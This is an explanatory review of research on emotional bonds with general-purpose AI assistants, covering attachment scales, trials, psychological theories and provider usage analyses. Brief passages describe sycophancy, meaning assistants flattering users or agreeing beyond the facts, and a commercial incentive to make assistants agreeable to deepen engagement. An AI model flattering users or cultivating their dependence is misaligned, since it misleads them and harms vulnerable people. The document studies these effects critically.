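# Emotional bonds with task-oriented AI assistants: why people attach to tools and which design choices deepen the attachment

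## Assistants, companions and what counts as a bond

An AI assistant is a general-purpose conversational system that a company offers mainly for tasks such as writing, coding, search and advice. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot are the best-known examples. Some people who start using an assistant for these tasks come to feel close to it. They confide in it, return to it for comfort, and grieve when the company changes or withdraws it. A bond here means any such feeling of closeness, whatever its strength or cause. Researchers have studied these bonds through surveys, interviews, usage records and experiments, but they disagree about which features of an assistant cause them and what to call them.

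Companies design and sell companion products such as Replika and Character.AI for friendship, romance or role-play. Customers usually pick a ready-made personality or shape one, and paid features usually cost $10 to $20 a month, according to Scientific American. Someone who grows fond of a Replika character has got what the product was for, so that attachment needs less explanation than fondness for a coding assistant, which the user never sought.

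In practice, assistants and companions overlap a good deal. They often run on the same underlying software. As of 2023, Replika used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 adapted for conversation, according to *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), and OpenAI also makes ChatGPT. Both kinds of product also talk in the first person. An assistant that has just corrected a spreadsheet formula will write "I'm sorry, that sounds hard" in the same window and the same voice if the user mentions a bad week.

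Users also decide what a conversation is for. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,026 UK adults before a trial. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most (68%) used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT for this, and only 5% had used a product built for companionship. In *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of Replika and ChatGPT users, participants formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, argue that design is partly to blame, because personality and warmth encourage people to treat the system as a social being. They consider this misleading for everyone and risky for vulnerable users.

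### Where an assistant's manner comes from

An assistant runs on a large language model, a program that calculates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, given the conversation so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text. At that stage it can continue a tax form or a love letter equally well, and it has no consistent way of speaking.

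Post-training can make an assistant sound like a friend even if nobody at the company decided that it should. In the classic procedure, people read two replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to make replies like the preferred one more probable. Often a second model, trained to predict the human ratings, replaces the raters so that the process can run at scale. If raters tend to prefer replies that open with a word of sympathy, then after many thousands of comparisons such openings become more common, including in conversations unlike any the raters saw. Developers also set the tone deliberately by writing standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and OpenAI now lets users choose between warmer and more businesslike tones.

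When Kirk and colleagues analysed a collection of people's stated preferences about AI, they found that the preferences differed mainly in manner, from "cheeky" and "affectionate" at one end to "technical" and "analytical" at the other. They also argue that the usual training method is flawed because raters judge single exchanges, while the public uses assistants for months, so the training favours whatever pleases at first. Other researchers have proposed this as a cause of sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery beyond what the facts warrant. The explanation is plausible, but the trial by Kirk and colleagues tested how people react to an AI's manner, so it could not show how commercial assistants acquired theirs.

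### How researchers measure a bond

The simplest measure is a single question, which is easy to repeat every week. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants reported weekly how sad they felt when conversations ended. The researchers used the answer as a proxy for separation distress, the sadness people feel when conversations end or they lose access. It is easy to read too much into this answer, since people also feel a little sad when a good film ends. The researchers also collected ratings of how far participants felt understood, how much they relied on the AI between sessions, and how comfortable they were with self-disclosure, which means telling the AI personal facts, feelings or experiences.

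Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, measured emotional dependence in a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people. Their score, from 1 to 5, combines distress at being apart from the chatbot with a sense of needing it. The average was 1.45 after a week of use, so any differences between groups are among mostly low scores. They used a separate scale for problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of life. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* reserves the word "dependence" for cases where a person has lost some control over their use or suffers harm from it, so the first score would not necessarily measure dependence by that definition.

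Other scales measure closeness without assuming that anything is wrong. *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships* (Yang and Oshio, 2025) adapts a standard approach to adult relationships and scores two tendencies, anxiety and avoidance. Anxiety is the need for emotional reassurance from the AI and the fear that it will respond inadequately, while avoidance is discomfort with closeness to it. The psychologists Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed a 15-item AI Attachment Scale across five studies with 1,259 people. Its three parts, described in *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, cover emotional closeness, the replacement of human contact by AI, and moral regard for the AI.

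All of these rely on self-reports, so Kirk and colleagues added a test of behaviour. At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI or leave. About 44% said goodbye, and they scored much higher on separation distress than those who left (65.6 points against 35.9). But in a parallel study, 28% of people who had talked to the AI only once also said goodbye, so a good part of the behaviour looks like ordinary politeness.

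### The HAABI scale

Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) thought that questionnaires adapted from human relationships might miss what is distinctive about bonds with AI, so in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* they built the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI) from users' own accounts. In May and June 2025 they recruited 52 adults aged 18 to 35 through the Chinese platforms Rednote and WeChat and interviewed each for about half an hour. They included only people who already had emotional exchanges with an AI, which 35 described as a romantic partner and 17 as a friend. Coders sorted 477 passages from the transcripts into 48 themes and six broader groups. The team then turned the participants' phrasing into 51 statements, rated from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree), and dropped two on expert advice.

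A survey of 673 Chinese users followed. Their average age was 23, and 81% mainly used general-purpose systems. The factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers rise and fall together, used only the answers of the 474 who described their AI as a confidant, friend, partner or family member. Half of these people's answers were used to find the grouping and the other half to check it. Twenty statements remained, five for each of four dimensions.

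| Dimension | What it covers | A sample item, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional realism | The sense that the connection is genuine and mutual | Believing that the AI genuinely cares about the user |
| Separation anxiety | Distress at disconnection or loss | Feeling heartbroken if a system update left the AI unable to recognise the user |
| Emotional investment | Confiding in the AI, and comforting it | Sharing feelings with the AI in times of emotional distress |
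| Romantic intimacy | Romantic fantasy and intimate exchanges | Enjoying intimate interactions with the AI |

As one would expect, average scores were lowest among people who regarded their AI as a tool or an assistant (2.23), higher among those who used it as a confidant (3.59), and highest among those who saw it as a friend, partner or relative (4.17). Among the 474, total scores correlated more strongly with the share of conversation that was emotional (0.44, where 1 is a perfect match) than with daily time spent (0.27), so the inventory seems to measure something other than heavy use. Users of role-play and companion apps scored about half a standard deviation above users of general-purpose systems, a moderate gap that leaves a great deal of overlap between the two groups.

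The inventory has limitations as a measure of bonds with assistants. Two thirds of the interviewees had a romantic AI partner, and a quarter of the statements concern romance, so someone with a deep but unromantic bond to a work assistant cannot reach the top of the scale. The team also removed all reverse-worded statements, because answers to them clustered together as a result of their wording. Without them, a respondent who tends to agree with everything will appear strongly bonded. The sample was young, Chinese and almost entirely university-educated.

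### What a randomised trial adds

If a survey shows that people who use a warm-sounding assistant feel closest to it, the warmth may have produced the closeness, or people who get close easily may have chosen the warm assistant. A randomised trial rules out the second explanation by assigning people to conditions at random. In a large sample, the groups then start out alike on average in loneliness, age and traits nobody measured. If they differ at the end by more than chance would produce, the condition caused the difference.

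Kirk and colleagues can make causal claims only about the three things they randomly assigned: how warm and sociable the model was, whether conversations concerned emotional or political topics, and whether the model had access to earlier chats. They did not randomly assign people to the month-long study or the single-session one, so the gap in goodbyes between the two, 44% against 28%, is only suggestive.

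Fang and colleagues assigned people to text or voice and to a type of conversation, but let them talk for longer than the daily minimum of five minutes. Their finding that heavier users were more emotionally dependent is therefore a correlation, and heavy use could lead to dependence or dependence to heavy use. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season might explain this.

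### The dispute over "attachment"

Used loosely, attachment to an assistant means that a user seeks it out for comfort and is distressed at losing it. Attachment theory, which the psychologists John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth developed from the ties between infants and their caregivers, has a stricter definition with four criteria: the person wants to stay close to the figure, turns to it as a safe haven when distressed, uses it as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when separated from it. For example, a toddler who falls in a playground uses a parent as a safe haven by running to them for comfort, and as a secure base by wandering off again once reassured.

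The clinical psychologist Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues applied this standard to existing research in a critical narrative review for *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. They examined 12 original studies from 2010 to 2025, ten peer-reviewed and two preprints, as Dolan (2026) reported in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots*. They concluded that people do form meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, but that the studies do not establish attachment in the strict sense or a distinct behavioural addiction. Much of their criticism is that researchers have used "attachment" and "addiction" for very different experiences, some of which amount to friendly company or a habit of seeking reassurance. Mitchell and Jeon, in *Exploring Emotional Connections*, had already found that research on emotional bonds with robots is seldom based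 on attachment theory.

The review's distinctions are more useful than its conclusion. The team had lost the logs of its original database search, had to check its sources again, and does not present the 12 studies as a complete set. The studies also mix physical robots with several generations of software. Although they did not demonstrate attachment, some users of current assistants may still be attached.

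Chen and colleagues think that the distress people feel at separation points to genuine attachment processes. They write that nearly every interviewee expressed strong distress at the prospect of losing the AI or its memories, but their own count is lower. Of the 52 interviewees, 33 described bad reactions to an AI that was unavailable or had lost its memory, and 20 turned to it when upset. Yang and Oshio think that attachment to AI may share a structure with attachment to people and pets, because the anxiety and avoidance they measured towards AI resemble the patterns people show towards both. Nearly three-quarters of the participants in their survey had sought advice from AI, and about 39% saw it as a constant, dependable presence, according to Cosmos' *Is your chatbot your friend?*.

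This reply is best supported for the safe haven and for distress at separation. The evidence for a secure base is thin, because people also seek advice from search engines, and none of HAABI's 20 statements covers whether the AI makes its user readier to face the rest of life. Chen and colleagues chose interviewees who had a bond, so the interviews show that such reactions occur but not how often.

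Some researchers prefer a new category, and *What is Digital Attachment?* proposes one for sustained, emotionally invested bonds with a digital entity that responds or seems to respond. Chen and colleagues concede that a theory about conscious human partners fits AI imperfectly. They note that a human bond ends when a partner withdraws or rejects someone, whereas a platform update can erase months of shared history with an AI overnight, and the user cannot prevent it.

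## Why a useful machine can come to feel like someone

Psychologists and computer scientists have several explanations for why people grow close to machines that do useful work. Most are older than today's assistants, and some began as theories about relationships between people. More than one can be true at once, but they link attachment to different features of an assistant, so they lead to different predictions about what would happen if a company removed one.

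In an invented example, Marta works in the accounts office of a building firm. One evening her manager blames her for late quarterly figures, although he was late sending her the data. She pastes his message into an assistant and asks for a reply that is firm but won't start a fight. The assistant drafts one and adds that it must be frustrating to take the blame for someone else's delay. Marta sends the email and uses the assistant every day for the next month, mostly for spreadsheets and letters. By the end of the month, she is also telling it how her day went.

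### Automatic social responses

The simplest explanation is that people react socially to anything that gives off social signals, before they have thought about what it is. An early case is ELIZA, a typed-conversation program that the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the mid-1960s and described in *ELIZA* (1966). The program searched the user's sentence for keywords, chose the highest-ranked one, split the sentence around it and fitted the pieces into a ready-made reply. For example, it could turn "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" When it found no keyword, it printed a remark with no content or went back to something from earlier in the conversation. The published design carried nothing over to the next conversation.

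Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time, typed a few sentences into it and then asked him to leave the room. Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's secretary*, searched the archives for her and accept that she used the program. They also found several versions of ELIZA's best-known sample conversation, which is with an unnamed "young lady", and suspect that this woman may be a composite of several users. The secretary's request may also have had little to do with the program, since few people like their boss to read over their shoulder.

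Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford used experiments rather than anecdotes to study how people respond to computers, under the name "computers are social actors". Their 1994 politeness experiment drew on people's tendency to judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks them directly than when a third party asks. Thirty students each used a computer to read 20 facts about American culture and take a 12-question test. The computer then displayed their results along with praise for its own teaching. Ten students rated the computer's performance on that same machine, ten on an identical machine in another room, and ten with pencil and paper. The researchers had kept social signals to a minimum, and the text on the screen referred to "this computer", never "I". Even so, the students who answered on the same machine gave it an average score of 5.6, compared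 with 4.5 from those who answered on the machine in the other room.

Further experiments found that people applied gender stereotypes to computers and favoured a computer on their own "team", while denying that computers warrant such treatment. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) concluded that these reactions are very common and that "thinking will not make it go away". They gave an evolutionary explanation, arguing that for nearly all of human history anything that talked back was a person, so the brain treats social signals as real by default.

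The original result has not held up well. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people, and both groups gave an average score of 5.7. She suggests that people respond socially only to technology that is new to them. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in a register of replications, lists another failed replication from 2020, which used robots. Heyselaar acknowledges another possible explanation for her result: participants today may assume that all computers are connected, and so be polite on both. Her averages are compatible with this, because 5.7 is closer to the original polite group's score than to the frank group's, but scores taken three decades apart are hard to compare.

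Assistants also give far stronger social signals than a desktop computer that never uses "I". *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the effect should hold for chatbots because of these signals and because chatbots are still new. If novelty causes the effect, Marta should feel it most on the first evening and least on day 30. If the signals cause it, it should last as long as the assistant keeps writing "I" and "sorry", and reminding her that she is talking to software should make little difference. The classic experiments cannot show which explanation is right because, as *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out, they typically used single sessions with machines that followed fixed rules.

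### Bonds with machines that do not converse

People can have some of these reactions to a machine that doesn't talk. For *My Roomba Is Rambo*, Sung, Guo and colleagues (2007) interviewed 30 owners of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that beeps but does not speak. Twenty-one had named it, 18 thought it had intentions, feelings or a character of its own, and three listed it as a family member when asked who lived in the household. Many saw signs of personality in its random movements, which the manufacturer had programmed so that it would cover the whole floor. One owner of several Roombas described one as crazy and another as refined, despite knowing that they ran much the same software. Another household hesitated when they had to exchange a broken Roomba called Spot, because they would get a different one back.

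The researchers recruited these owners from an online forum for enthusiasts, so we can't tell from the numbers how common such feelings are. But owners in a small study of ordinary families, described by the US National Science Foundation, also named their robots and talked to them. One woman called hers Manuel and explained that "it has a personality".

Soldiers who work with bomb-disposal robots have more reason not to get attached, since their job is to send the robot towards the explosive. Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 of them for her doctorate. Many named their robots, usually after a celebrity, wife or girlfriend, according to Armstrong's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*. When a robot blew up, they were first angry at losing expensive equipment, but some also spoke of a "poor little guy" or of holding a funeral. All of them still defined the robot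 as a mechanical tool, and they said the risk of losing it did not affect their decisions. Carpenter (2013), in *The Quiet Professional*, found that the soldiers did not expect of the robots what they expected of human teammates.

So people can name a machine, worry about it and miss it without thinking it is a person, even if it never speaks. But these bonds seem mild, and nobody in either study reported confiding in the robot. The robots also move and share a room with their owners, unlike an assistant. One man felt closer to his Roomba than to his mopping robot because the Roomba worked where he spent his time. If general social reflexes fully explained attachment, bonds with assistants would be much like bonds with vacuum cleaners. The remaining explanations concern what conversation and repeated use could add.

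### Disclosure in small steps

Social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor published in 1973, holds that people become close by telling each other more about themselves, including more private things. It compares a person to an onion, with someone first revealing something from an outer layer, such as a complaint about work. If the listener is kind or helpful, a slightly more private disclosure seems worth the risk. *Tailored to you* (2026) distinguishes the breadth of disclosure (how many topics, in how much detail) from its depth (how private they are). According to *A First Look*, a textbook on communication theory, people grow close quickly at first and then more slowly, and most relationships stall before they reach stable intimacy.

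People may open up to a machine faster than to another person. They hold back from other people because they fear embarrassment or a bad opinion, and someone who thinks no human is listening has less to fear. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) tested this with an animated on-screen interviewer that asked participants about their health and feelings. The team told some participants that the interviewer was automatic and others that a person in another room was controlling it. In each group, software controlled the interviewer for some participants and a hidden person controlled it for the rest. Participants who thought it was a computer reported less fear of disclosure and less effort to make a good impression. Whether software or a person was actually in control affected neither.

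This design isolates the effect of the belief well, but the analysis is weaker. The researchers excluded participants whose answer about who was in control did not match what they had been told, along with some other sessions, leaving 154 of 239 people. Contrary evidence includes an experiment, cited in *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, in which people shared more with a human than with a humanoid robot. In medicine, distrust of automated advice may outweigh the relief at not being judged, according to research reviewed in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*.

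Researchers have tested the theory mainly on users of Replika, a companion chatbot. For *My chatbot companion*, they interviewed 18 people who had befriended it. Most began out of curiosity, with superficial talk, and confided more as their trust grew. Because the interviewees had all befriended the chatbot already, the study cannot show how many other users never got past small talk. A follow-up study, *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* (2022), tracked 25 users for 12 weeks. Their relationships developed gradually, mostly as the theory predicts, but they differed widely in when they began to confide. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes that the theory also implies a loop in which disclosure creates closeness, which invites more disclosure.

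Marta skips the small talk because the assistant cannot draft a good reply to her manager unless she explains the quarrel. The task draws out something she might not have told a new colleague for weeks. Two design features encourage her to confide in the assistant: the absence of an audience and the follow-up questions. *Tailored to you* likens responsive chatbots to "openers", people whose attentiveness gets others to talk about themselves. The theory predicts that people who discuss personal matters with an assistant will grow closer to it than people who use it equally often for spreadsheets.

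Disclosure between people is usually mutual, however, especially early on, and an assistant has no private life to reveal. Developers can have it talk as if it had one, but *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* reports mixed results from studies of this. One chatbot that disclosed things about itself led users to share deeper thoughts over time, while another failed to create intimacy even though it answered users' disclosures with deep ones of its own. If close bonds require mutual disclosure, most bonds with assistants should stay shallow however much the user confides.

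### Perceived responsiveness

If the assistant had answered Marta with a link to the firm's complaints procedure, she would have revealed just as much but felt no closer to it. The psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver proposed in 1988 that whether disclosure leads to intimacy depends on the listener's response. The person who disclosed judges whether that response shows understanding, acceptance and care. This judgement, called perceived responsiveness, is theirs alone, so a charming fraud may seem more responsive than a devoted but clumsy friend.

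Weizenbaum had noticed the same thing in ELIZA's users. He modeled the program on a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem wise while knowing almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum stressed that the patient supplies this assumption, which protects the patient's "sense of being heard and understood". A modern assistant leaves much less for the user to supply. Its reply to Marta mentions the late data and correctly identifies who was at fault.

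*Talking Past the Machine* (2026) describes a model, proposed by Boyd and Markowitz, that attributes users' attachment mainly to mirroring. In this model, the AI adopts the user's vocabulary and phrasing, which looks like mutual responsiveness and makes the user feel closer and more trusting, although no mental state lies behind it. Quick replies probably help too, since people in conversation tend to take silence as a sign of disagreement or rejection, even when a bad connection causes it.

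*Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* cites two studies in which people in a bad mood benefited more from telling a robot about their troubles than from writing about them in a journal or on social media. This suggests that getting a response adds to the relief of venting, but doesn't establish it, because a robot differs from a journal in many other ways.

Care is the hardest of the three components to explain. Marta can see from the text that the assistant has kept track of her problem and does not blame her. But people often judge care by what the other party gives up, and the assistant gives up nothing, unlike a sister who loses sleep to answer the phone at midnight. The theory therefore allows two predictions. If the words are enough, a responsive reply should work equally well whoever the user thinks wrote it. If care depends on sacrifice or sincerity, the same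 reply should have less effect when the user knows it came from an AI. Either way, the quality of individual replies should matter more than the number of conversations, and a warm, specific reply should produce some closeness within a single session.

### A source of comfort that is always available

One explanation draws on attachment theory, in which a safe haven is someone a person turns to for comfort when upset. Each time people find comfort in one place, they become more likely to go there first the next time. For example, Marta might be unable to sleep after a late call from her manager, when her sister is in bed and her friends have work in the morning. The assistant answers within seconds, in its usual even tone. After several such nights, she may open it before she considers calling anyone.

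The important design feature is therefore dependable availability. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* describes an experiment in which people talked to a social robot ten times over five weeks. Over that time, they found its replies more comforting and felt less lonely, which fits the idea that comfort builds with repetition. But they also disclosed more, so the result fits social penetration theory just as well.

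Attachment usually forms slowly, which is a difficulty for this explanation. In the 1990s the psychologists Cindy Hazan and Debra Zeifman studied how people shift their attachments from parents to friends and partners. They found that people usually seek the new person's company first, then turn to them for comfort, and only later rely on them as a secure base. A full attachment to a romantic partner typically took about two years. If bonds with assistants develop at a similar pace, a month is long enough for Marta to start seeking comfort from hers but too short for attachment in psychology's strict sense. A four-week trial that found no attachment would then be weak evidence that such attachment doesn't form.

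Over shorter periods, the theory predicts that Marta's personal conversations should cluster after quarrels and at night, when other people are hard to reach, instead of spreading evenly over the working day. An outage should also upset her more on a bad day than on a good one. Someone who merely enjoys talking to the assistant would show both patterns less clearly.

### Wanting and liking

People can keep coming back to something they enjoy less and less. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson explain this by separating "liking", the pleasure of having something, from "wanting", the pull towards it. In their experiments, rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, no longer looked for food. But they showed the same signs of pleasure as before when the researchers put sugar on their tongues. Berridge and other colleagues later found that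 mice with unusually high dopamine worked harder for a sweet reward without seeming to enjoy it more. Robinson and Berridge used the distinction to explain drug addiction, in which craving can grow while pleasure fades.

With an assistant, the process would begin with a reward, which for Marta is the relief of having dealt with the email. Through repetition, whatever comes before the relief becomes a trigger. After two weeks, seeing her manager's name in her inbox is enough to make her turn to the assistant, and by the fourth week she does so even for messages she could answer in ten seconds. The sympathetic phrases no longer please her as they did on the first evening, and some of them irritate her. Fast replies, notifications, or an offer of further help at the end of every answer would strengthen such a habit.

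The evidence on chatbots is thin. Heyselaar cites a three-week study in which people's ratings of intimacy and likability fell with each conversation they had with a social chatbot. Their enthusiasm also faded, so this looks like ordinary boredom, with wanting and liking both falling. To support the theory, a study would have to find that, over several weeks, people rate the conversations as less enjoyable or engaging but seek them out more and find it harder to stop.

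Craving for an AI assistant is hard to measure. Researchers can see how hard a mouse works for sugar, but some people use an assistant because their job requires them to write emails, so daily use is weak evidence of craving. Researchers can use questionnaires to ask whether people feel a pull towards the assistant, but the answers may reflect how useful they find it. Better signs would be that people keep using it after finishing the task or have tried to use it less.

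### Invested effort

By the end of the month, Marta has learned to use the assistant well. She knows that it writes too formally unless she pastes in an earlier email as a model, and she keeps a page of instructions that work. She has corrected its mistakes about her firm so often that she can predict them. Another assistant might be just as good, but she would have to learn its habits.

The effort Marta has put into her assistant can bind her to it both practically and emotionally. Switching would take time and make her work worse for a while. She may also value the assistant partly because she has worked on it, if the IKEA effect applies to software. In experiments on this effect, people offered more money for a plain storage box they had assembled themselves than others offered for the same box ready-made.

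The Roomba owners put a surprising amount of work into their robots. Twenty-seven of the 30 households changed their homes to suit the robot, for instance by raising cables and moving furniture. One woman threw out a shaggy rug that kept catching in its brushes, and another participant bought a refrigerator with enough space underneath for the robot. Most owners also spent about 15 minutes cleaning the robot nearly every time they used it. Sung and colleagues think this work brought the owners closer to their robots, though people who were already fond of a robot may simply have been willing to do more for it.

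On this explanation, the design features that deepen a bond include practical ones, such as custom instructions, saved projects and the difficulty of exporting them. If this explanation is right, even people who never confide in an assistant will be upset at losing it, in proportion to the work they have put in. If the loss is only practical, the upset should fade once they have learned to use a replacement. Grief that lasts longer would need one of the other explanations. Asking users only whether they miss an old model therefore cannot separate affection from inconvenience.

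### Stumbling into emotional support

None of the explanations so far accounts for how a person who wants help with an email ends up talking about feelings. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that this usually happens by accident. They compare it to friendship at work, where one collaborator mentions something personal, the other is kind about it, and the relationship changes. Their examples include a worker who vents about a colleague while asking for help with a tense email, almost exactly as Marta did on her first evening, and a patient who reveals a fear about their health while preparing questions for a doctor. The assistant may then validate the feeling, suggest another way to see the situation or offer a way to cope, which encourages the user to say more.

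Shi and colleagues argue that a good reply from an AI surprises people, because most don't expect much sympathy from software. They then revise their opinion of what AI can do and turn to it sooner next time. The researchers call this path dependence, meaning that early choices make later choices in the same direction easier and changing course harder. They think it is stronger with an AI than with a person, because human support varies so much. A friend is sometimes busy, tired or distracted, and after a month of instant, patient replies from an AI, that friend may seem like more trouble than before. They also think commercial incentives add to the pull, because companies that want people to spend more time with a product have reason to make it agreeable and flattering.

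The argument's main evidence that preferences shift is the four-week trial of ChatGPT by Fang and colleagues. The argument also leads to a proposal that lawmakers regulate general-purpose assistants as well as companion products.

The account of how attachment begins is persuasive, and it explains why the category of product matters less than one might expect. Path dependence is harder to establish. If Marta finds that the assistant listens well and so uses it more for that, she has learned something true about the product, as people do when they return to a good dentist. Strict path dependence requires an early accident to have lasting effects. Suppose two people with the same temperament and the same troubles start using an assistant in the same week, and one happens to get a kind reply where the other gets a flat one. If attachment is path dependent, they should come to differ in whom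 they confide in, and still differ months later, even if the second person has since had a few kind replies too. If they converge, the first experience had little lasting effect.

It is also unclear why talking to an assistant should make it harder to go back to people. Marta can tell the assistant about her manager at eleven and tell her sister the next morning. Going back becomes harder only if she stops calling her sister for long enough that the relationship weakens, or if the assistant makes her less tolerant of an ordinary, distracted listener. Both are possible, and researchers could measure each directly. A change in which of the two she says she prefers to talk to would not show that either had happened.

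### Where the predictions differ

Following people for a few weeks could separate some of these explanations. A reaction to novelty should be strongest at the start and then fade. Closeness based on disclosure should rise quickly and level off, while attachment should take much longer to develop. The theory of wanting and liking predicts that the two will diverge over time. Comparing conversations on different topics would be another test, because automatic social responses and invested effort should occur whether someone is working on a spreadsheet or sharing a secret.

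They also disagree about whether an assistant needs memory and what should happen if the company replaces it overnight with one that is equally capable and warm.

| Explanation | Does closeness depend on memory? | Effect of an equally good replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic social responses | No, one exchange is enough | Very little, as the new assistant gives the same signals |
| Social penetration | Yes, or each conversation starts again from the outer layer | A large setback, because the replacement knows nothing |
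| Perceived responsiveness | Only so far as being remembered feels like being cared for | Little, if the replies feel as understanding as before |
| Attachment functions | Not for comfort, though a shared history may make one assistant hard to replace | Distress, even though comfort is still on offer |
| Wanting and liking | No, the habit and its triggers are in the user | Little, as long as the reward and its triggers stay the same |
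| Invested effort | Partly, since stored information is some of what the user has built up | Frustration that fades as the user relearns |
| Stumbling into support | No, the user's changed beliefs are enough | Little, because the user still expects support from AI |

If a trial found that people grow equally close to assistants with and without memory, the result would be most damaging to social penetration theory. Its defenders could reply that Marta remembers every conversation, and may feel that she has a history with the assistant even if it has no record of one. She can also keep a single conversation open for weeks, so much of what she typed earlier may still be available to the model without any special memory feature. A fair test would therefore have to make people begin new conversations, and check whether those with the memory feature noticed that the assistant used details from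 earlier ones.

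## How common such bonds are and who forms them

Nobody has a direct count of the people who feel close to an AI assistant. Companies can search their records for emotional conversations, but what people typed may differ from what they felt. Survey respondents have to remember their feelings and be willing to admit them. Published figures range from 0.03% to 70%, mostly because researchers counted different things.

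### Emotional signals in ChatGPT conversations

For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab searched more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotion. They used a language model to read the conversations so that no person saw them.

They wrote 25 classifiers, each a question that the model answers with yes, no or unsure. Five broad ones cover loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence. If the model answers yes to a broad question, the software runs the narrower ones linked to it, from a set of 20. Twelve of the 20 concern the user, such as whether they are seeking support or expressing affection. Six concern the assistant, such as whether it calls the user "honey", and two concern an exchange between them. For example, if Marta, the invented accounts clerk,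 wrote that nobody at work listens to her, the model might answer yes on loneliness and then check whether she was seeking support.

Skipping the narrow questions saves a lot of computing, since most conversations have little emotional content. But a conversation that the broad questions miss is never checked with the narrow ones. The researchers tested the classifiers on only a small set of examples, and they treat the results as describing broad patterns, with some individual conversations misclassified.

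The main analysis covered Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud in real time. The researchers defined heavy users as anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of voice messages on at least one day, and compared them with a random sample of voice users. Heavy users triggered every classifier more often than the random sample did, and triggered the pet-name classifier more than twice as often.

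The heavy users also differed greatly from one another. The researchers looked more closely at about 6,000 of them who spoke mainly English. On most classifiers, most of these people scored close to zero, often showing the sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. The researchers ranked users separately for each classifier, so the top tenth for loneliness and the top tenth for affection may be partly different people. The analysis left out anyone who confides in ChatGPT only by typing, as Marta does.

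Phang and colleagues then checked whether heavy users became more emotional over time. For those with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that showed each sign. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a small group's rose. This suggests that heavy use does not usually increase emotional involvement, at least over the three months of the study. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something in the users' lives caused the rise in the small group.

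In a separate set of 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024, most classifiers went off three to ten times as often in voice as in text. Hearing a voice may not be what made people more emotional. The older Standard Voice Mode, which turned speech into text and read out a text model's reply, set off the classifiers slightly more often than the newer mode, which processes speech directly. If a more lifelike voice were the cause, the newer mode should have set them off more often, although the researchers suggest that users had not yet got used to it. People may also choose voice when they feel like talking. The four-week trial by Fang and colleagues is better evidence on that point because it assigned people to use voice at random.

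The team also surveyed voice users and got 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from heavy users. Heavy users answered much like the rest, though they were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and slightly more upset by changes to its voice or personality. Only a minority of either group called it a friend. Many of the intended respondents probably never saw the survey, because it appeared on ChatGPT's website and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

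The researchers could compare survey answers with conversations for about 400 people. In their conversations, those who called ChatGPT a friend in the survey were more often seeking support, expressing affection and describing it in human terms. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect something users would recognise.

### Support and companionship on Claude

Anthropic, Claude's maker, examined about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025 for *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025). In 2.9% of them, people wanted relationship advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, or romantic or sexual role-play, not counting requests to write something, such as a story or a cover letter. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Romantic or sexual role-play made up less than 0.1%, which Anthropic attributes to training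 Claude to discourage it.

Most of the 2.9% therefore has little to do with bonds. Someone who asks how to get a flatmate to wash up is seeking interpersonal advice, and may feel nothing for Claude afterwards. The companionship category comes closer because it covers users who seek friendship, social support, relief from loneliness or an emotional connection, though they may not have found what they sought.

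Anthropic also noticed that longer coaching and counselling conversations sometimes turned into companionship, even though the person had come for something else. This fits Shi and colleagues' argument that people find emotional support without looking for it. But Anthropic did not say how often this happened, and it studied each conversation separately, whereas Shi and colleagues describe a change over weeks.

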